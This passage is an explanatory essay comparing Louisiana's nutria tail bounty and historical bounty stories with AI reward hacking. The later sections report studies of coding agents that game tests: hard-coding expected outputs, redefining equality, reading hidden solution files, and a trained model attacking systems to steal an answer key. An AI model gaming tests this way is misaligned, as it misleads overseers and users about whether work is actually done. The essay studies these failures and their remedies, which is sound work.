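The largest total in 2024-25 was 63,118 tails, but participants can register assistants, and each total combines everything delivered under one registration. One person would have had to collect 478 tails a day for all 132 days of the season, which sounds impossible. If the 83 tails near Lafitte were one man's take for a night, six people hunting at that rate every day would slightly exceed the season's largest total.

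The total was also not a complete anomaly, since the largest in the previous season was 47,856. A big team with access to a lot of good marsh could plausibly reach either number, so neither is evidence of fraud.

The concentration of payments affects where the department should look for cheating. A large operation could take in tails from unregistered hunters without the extras being noticed. But auditors could check about 30% of the tail payments by examining only the two largest operations. Someone who controls the hunting over a large area also has more to gain from sparing breeding animals, because rivals get fewer of the young. No public evidence suggests that either of the two largest operations does this.

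### Cobras, rats and pigs

The German economist Horst Siebert named the cobra effect in 2001 after a story about colonial Delhi. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) calls the story apocryphal and finds little historical evidence for it. In the story, the British paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred them. When the government found out and stopped paying, the breeders released their snakes, leaving more cobras than before.

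Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* traces the rumour that people bred cobras for bounties through newspapers and government files. In 1872 the Madras government began paying two annas for each venomous snake. Claims rose from 74 in March of that year to 425,057 in March 1873, and two months later the government halved the payment and limited it to cobras. A newspaper reported an allegation that people were breeding cobras, but doubted it because wild snakes were so plentiful. In 1877 officials in Bombay argued that higher rewards would encourage breeding, but cited no cases.

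In 1887 Bombay's government asked the local natural history society whether people were breeding snakes for the reward. The society's secretary called breeding "highly improbable" and said that, as far as he knew, cobras had never bred in captivity. He thought the rumour came from people who collected wild eggs and kept them until they hatched, to claim the reward for any venomous young. In 1891 Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical adviser to the British government on India, argued that breeding would never pay because the snakes took so long to grow.

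Fayrer's argument is weaker than it looks, because if people could claim the bounty for hatchlings, they had no need to raise adults. The society behind the investigation is a snake conservation group that wants people to stop using the term "cobra effect", and its evidence comes mainly from Madras, Bombay and Bengal, not Delhi. Even so, the society found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. The cobra story is a useful description of how a bounty could go wrong, but it isn't evidence that people bred cobras to collect one.

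Hanoi's rat bounty is much better documented. The French authorities there introduced it in 1902 because they feared that rats in the new sewers would spread plague. In *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert 2018), the historian Michael Vann explained that officials asked for tails because they didn't want thousands of dead rats at city hall. Vann had found about a hundred daily tallies in a French archive. The count rose from a few hundred rats a day to more than 20,000 at its peak, then fell to zero by July.

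After about three months, officials noticed rats without tails running around outside the city. They then discovered rat farms in suburban villages and a black market across northern Vietnam. Vann told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* that people also cut off rats' tails and released the rats to breed more. The tallies contained no explanation, so Vann pieced the story together from other archives, memoirs and medical records.

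People in Hanoi therefore both bred rats and cut the tails off live ones. Rats are small and can live on scraps, so a bounty of about a penny may have covered the cost of raising one. A villager who farmed rats could also expect to collect the young, unlike most hunters who might release a nutria into open marsh. But Vann's interviews don't establish how many of the tails were obtained by cheating, or whether Hanoi ended up with more rats than it would have without the bounty.

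Feral pig numbers did rise during a bounty at Fort Benning, a US Army base in Georgia. The base began paying $25 for each tail in June 2007 and raised the bounty to $40 the following January. Ditchkoff, Holtfreter and Williams (2017), in *Effectiveness of a Bounty Program for Reducing Wild Pig Densities*, used automatic cameras to estimate pig numbers in two parts of the base. By February 2008 participants had killed 1,138 pigs across the base, at a cost of $57,296 including traps and bait. Over the same period, the estimated density rose from 1.52 to 3.52 pigs per square kilometre in the southern area. In the northern area it rose from 1.58 to 1.95, a change small enough to be sampling error.

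Ditchkoff and colleagues explain the increase in pigs at Fort Benning without fraud, although popular accounts of the bounty often mention people buying pig tails from meat processors. Participants spread 40 tons of corn and 30 tons of kitchen waste as bait, which probably helped the pigs breed. In the southern area, 45% of the pigs they killed were adult males, whose deaths do little to slow population growth. The bounty also added few kills, because hunters had already been taking an average of 939 pigs a year without it.

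The end of a drought and an unusually large acorn crop that autumn may also have contributed to the increase in pigs. The southern area, where participants could use bait, had different habitat from the northern area, where they couldn't. The study shows that the bounty failed to reduce the number of pigs, but not how much of the increase it caused.

Louisiana's bounty changed behaviour much more. The harvest rose more than twelvefold in the first season, so most of that season's payments probably went to kills that would not otherwise have happened. But the state pays the same $6 for a male as for a breeding female, so even a legitimate claim can be for a kill that does little to reduce the population.

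### Whether Louisiana has a cobra effect

Louisiana's bounty would have a cobra effect only if it left the coast with more nutria, or more damaged marsh, than there would have been without it. Fraud such as submitting a tail twice or bringing one from north of the boundary costs the state $6 a tail but adds no nutria to the coast. Only breeding, releasing or sparing animals could add to the population.

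The fall in estimated damage makes a cobra effect unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because something else could have reduced the damage despite the bounty. The number of kills is stronger evidence. Even if half of the 7.08 million tails were false, participants would still have killed more than 3.5 million nutria. To offset those kills, they would have had to add animals on a scale that would be very hard to hide.

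Widespread tail-cutting would also leave visible evidence, as it did in Hanoi. Participants turn in about 300,000 tails in a typical season, so if many of them were cutting off tails and releasing the nutria, others would keep finding tailless animals. There appear to be no public reports of this, although hunters are not required to report such animals.

The 2023 allegations describe the same trick people used in Hanoi, but they concern one man. The evidence suggests ordinary cheating of unknown extent, not a cobra effect. Trappers may also be sparing enough nutria to keep the population higher than it could be, but that would make the bounty less effective without making it worse than no bounty.

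## What the bounty can illustrate about AI systems that game their objectives

Writers on AI safety often explain badly chosen objectives with stories about bounties. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the Hanoi rat tails, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) uses the Delhi cobras, and *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) uses both. No AI text appears to use Louisiana's nutria bounty, so the comparison below is new.

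These stories illustrate Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart's original 1975 version was narrower. Writing about monetary policy, he observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control.

The AI version of the problem is called specification gaming, which DeepMind (2020) defines as behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives the example of a boat in a racing game that earned the most points by looping around a harbour instead of finishing the race, even though it repeatedly caught fire. Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking when an AI system learns it from its training reward, though many now use the term for any cheating on a task.

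### Failures with and without cheating

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure can diverge from the goal it stands for. Only one of them requires a second party with goals of its own.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when a proxy equals the goal plus some random error, so the proxy's highest values tend to include large errors. Louisiana's drought-driven harvest of 2023-24 fits this pattern, since estimated damage rose even though the high tail count alone would have made the season look excellent.

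Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimizing a proxy moves it into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Louisiana has probably not reached that point, but the harvest model of Dedah and colleagues implies that at a high enough bounty the tail count would fall while the marsh recovered.

In causal Goodhart, the payer's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. For example, if LDWF began accepting shorter tails, the tail count could rise without trappers killing any more nutria.

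Adversarial Goodhart involves other people's goals. The man who allegedly cut tails off live nutria is an example, as would be anyone who bred the animals or lied about where they came from. A trapper who obeys every rule and hunts wherever nutria are easiest to find is also an example. Manheim and Garrabrant call both kinds of response to an incentive "cobra effects", whether or not the original problem gets worse. Louisiana has a cobra effect by their definition, but probably not by the usual one, which requires the problem to get worse.

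There is much better evidence that trappers honestly collect tails outside the areas with the most damage than that they cheat. Terrebonne Parish has most of the damage but supplies few of the tails, and catching every cheat would not move the trappers there. The public record of fraud consists of a few cases.

### Tails and passing tests

Coding agents are AI systems that write, edit and run software with little supervision. Developers often train and evaluate them with automatic tests, because nobody has time to read all the code. The parts of this arrangement match Louisiana's fairly closely:

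| Part | Louisiana | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Marsh that keeps its plants | A program that does what its user needs |
| Proxy | Tails, at $6 each | Passing tests, which earn reward |
| Check on the proxy | Collection station | Automatic grader |
| Separate check on the goal | Helicopter survey | Held-out tests, which the agent never sees |
| Cheating | A tail from a live nutria | Code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer |
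| Honest shortfall | Tails from undamaged marsh | Code that works in the tests but fails in ordinary use |

In Rudner and Toner's terms, healthy marsh would be the ideal specification, paying $6 for a whole tail would be the design specification, and what trappers actually do would be the revealed specification.

Suppose a delivery firm's program should charge $5 a parcel plus $2 per kilogram, but a bug leaves out the weight charge. The developer asks an agent to fix it and supplies three tests, which check for prices of $7 for 1 kg, $11 for 3 kg and $25 for 10 kg. The honest fix is to add the missing $2 per kilogram. The agent could instead leave the bug in place and write code that returns those three prices for those three weights. It would pass all three tests and get full marks, but a customer with a 4 kg parcel would still pay $5 instead of $13.

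The tests really do pass, just as a tail cut from a live nutria is a real tail, but the bug is still there. The agent could also edit the tests to expect the wrong prices, which would be more like a station employee recording a false count.

A held-out test for 4 kg would expose the hard-coded prices. The helicopter survey is less precise, because nobody can tell from bare marsh which tails, if any, were false. Both checks work only if they are kept separate from the reward.

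### What models do when they can cheat

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 model on two sets of software tasks. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) says that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on the first set and more than 43 times as often on the second, where it could read the whole scoring program. In one case, o3 redefined equality so that any answer would match the correct one.

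Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference on one task METR tested. The model planned to cheat in 80% of runs, both under the original instructions and when METR added "Please do not cheat". *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints these figures. METR ran each version only 20 times, so it could have missed a modest effect.

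Cheating is often hard to tell from a clever solution. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by altering the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. They told agents to follow the instructions, so any agent that passed had cheated. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on real software projects when a single test was wrong, but only 2.9% of a set of short, self-contained problems.

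Zhong and colleagues also tried several remedies. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but made agents worse at ordinary tasks. Letting an agent stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% on tasks whose tests contradicted each other, but it reduced the rate much less for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

Newer models still cheat, but some respond better to instructions. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, added a folder with the solution and the tests to each of 89 tasks, and recorded whether agents opened those files:

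- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 34.5% of tasks without a warning, in 15.9% after a general warning against exploiting weaknesses, and never when told not to open solutions or tests.
- Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 47.7% without a warning and 59.8% after the general one. It still did so in 16.3% when told not to read that particular folder.

The figures without a warning probably overstate cheating, so the figures after a warning are better evidence. Without the warning, a note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid reading them, and in one run Claude Opus 5 told the user it had read them.

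Measured rates of cheating vary widely between benchmarks. When Roth and colleagues ran four of their five models on ImpossibleBench, the models cheated on 78 to 100% of the tasks, but the same models cheated on at most 2% of the tasks in another benchmark, EvilGenie.

Models seem more likely to cheat when a task is hard, as a trapper would be when nutria are scarce. Roth and colleagues saw more cheating on harder tasks. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that nearly every model tested tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui thinks the models learned this from training tasks that leaked their answers.

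*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest match to tail counts and a helicopter survey. It had agents build 30 programs, ranging from a small data parser to the core of an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, while held-out tests checked whether the features worked together. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the held-out ones. The gap was wider on larger programs, and its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size.

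In one task, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. It wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, it produced a 2,900-line table of the correct outputs for the visible tests. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The software choosing between the attempts kept the table because it scored higher.

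Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking by the whole gap between visible and held-out scores. That gap is a poor estimate of cheating because much of it comes from honest failures, like tails taken from marsh that nutria had not visibly damaged.

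According to Rogero, nobody has found a solution that keeps working as models become more capable, and studies conflict on whether more capable models cheat more often. The consequences of cheating have become more serious, however. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues studied how a model might come to game its objectives. They trained a model at Anthropic on 80 sets of tasks that they knew it could exploit. In simulations, the model then attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, which it had never done before the training. It behaved well in tests without an obvious grader, so ordinary checks could easily have missed the problem.

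### Where trappers and models differ

A trapper can weigh the gain from a false tail against the work and the risk of jail. Training can lead a model to game its objective without any such calculation. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempts that score high more likely.

Suppose 1% of attempts hard-code the answers and always pass, while the rest are honest and pass a tenth of the time. If each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to how often it passes, cheating rises to 9% of attempts after one round, 50% after two and 91% after three. Real training usually changes a model more gradually, but it pushes in the same direction.

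The resulting habit can continue after the reward stops. Trappers would have no reason to cut tails off live nutria if the state stopped paying, but o3 cheated in METR's tests even though it received no reward for its scores there. Other models may be more like trappers and adapt to whatever they expect the grader to reward. OpenAI has tested for this by giving a model new beliefs about the grader and checking whether its behaviour changes. A change doesn't prove that the model is adapting to the grader, since it may assume that the user wants the same thing, so the method has to separate the two explanations.

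People also seem more reluctant to cheat than they would be if they cared only about money. METR paid human testers more for better scores and knew of only one who cheated the way the models did. The humans had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

Punishment also affects models and trappers differently. If developers penalise every cheat that a monitor catches, training can favour the cheats that the monitor misses, so METR suggests fixing the scoring program instead. Louisiana's whole-tail rule is a fix of that kind. Developers can also tell a model during training that reward hacking is allowed, which is called inoculation prompting. Rogero reports that this can stop the habit from spreading into other bad behaviour, whereas telling trappers that fraud was allowed would presumably just lead to more of it. The method has gaps, and researchers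 don't fully understand why it works.

AI agents can also find and spread tricks faster than bounty participants can. Louisiana can change its rules between seasons, and a new trick would have to spread among a couple of hundred active participants. An agent can try many tricks in a few hours, and once training has strengthened one, every copy of the model has it. Giving an agent more time to search for a solution doesn't reliably help either. Zhao and colleagues found that longer searches sometimes widened the gap between visible and held-out scores. Developers do have one advantage over LDWF, because they can record every file an agent opens.

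### Proxies that are good enough

The bounties in AI texts are famous because they went wrong, or supposedly did, so they are a poor guide to how often proxies fail. Even Synthesis AI's *AI Safety II*, a blog article whose writer doubts the cobra story, replaces it with Hanoi's rat bounty, which is also known for going wrong. Louisiana is a useful counterexample. The state has paid for an imperfect proxy for more than two decades, and damage has fallen greatly. Whatever share of that fall the bounty caused, its flaws didn't prevent it.

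Machine learning has similar cases. Rudner and Toner point out that much of the field's progress has come on tasks that have good enough proxies. Predicting the next word is only a rough stand-in for giving a sensible answer, but it has worked very well.

Manheim and Garrabrant regard regressional Goodhart as unavoidable, but a noisy proxy can still be worth pursuing. If the goal G and the error are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected value of the goal for a given score M is

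E(G | M) = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error))

When the two variances are equal, the goal still improves, on average by half as much as the score. But Synthesis AI describes a mathematical model by El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) in which the highest scores can accompany terrible results when extreme errors are common.

Nutria tails are less open to extreme errors than many software tests. Killing the animal is usually the easiest way to get its tail, and a dead nutria eats no plants, even if it came from marsh that was in no danger. In the compiler task, however, the easiest way to get a high score was to use a table that compiled nothing.

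Zhao and colleagues tried to close off such routes by adding tests that combine several features, with mixed results. The gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler.
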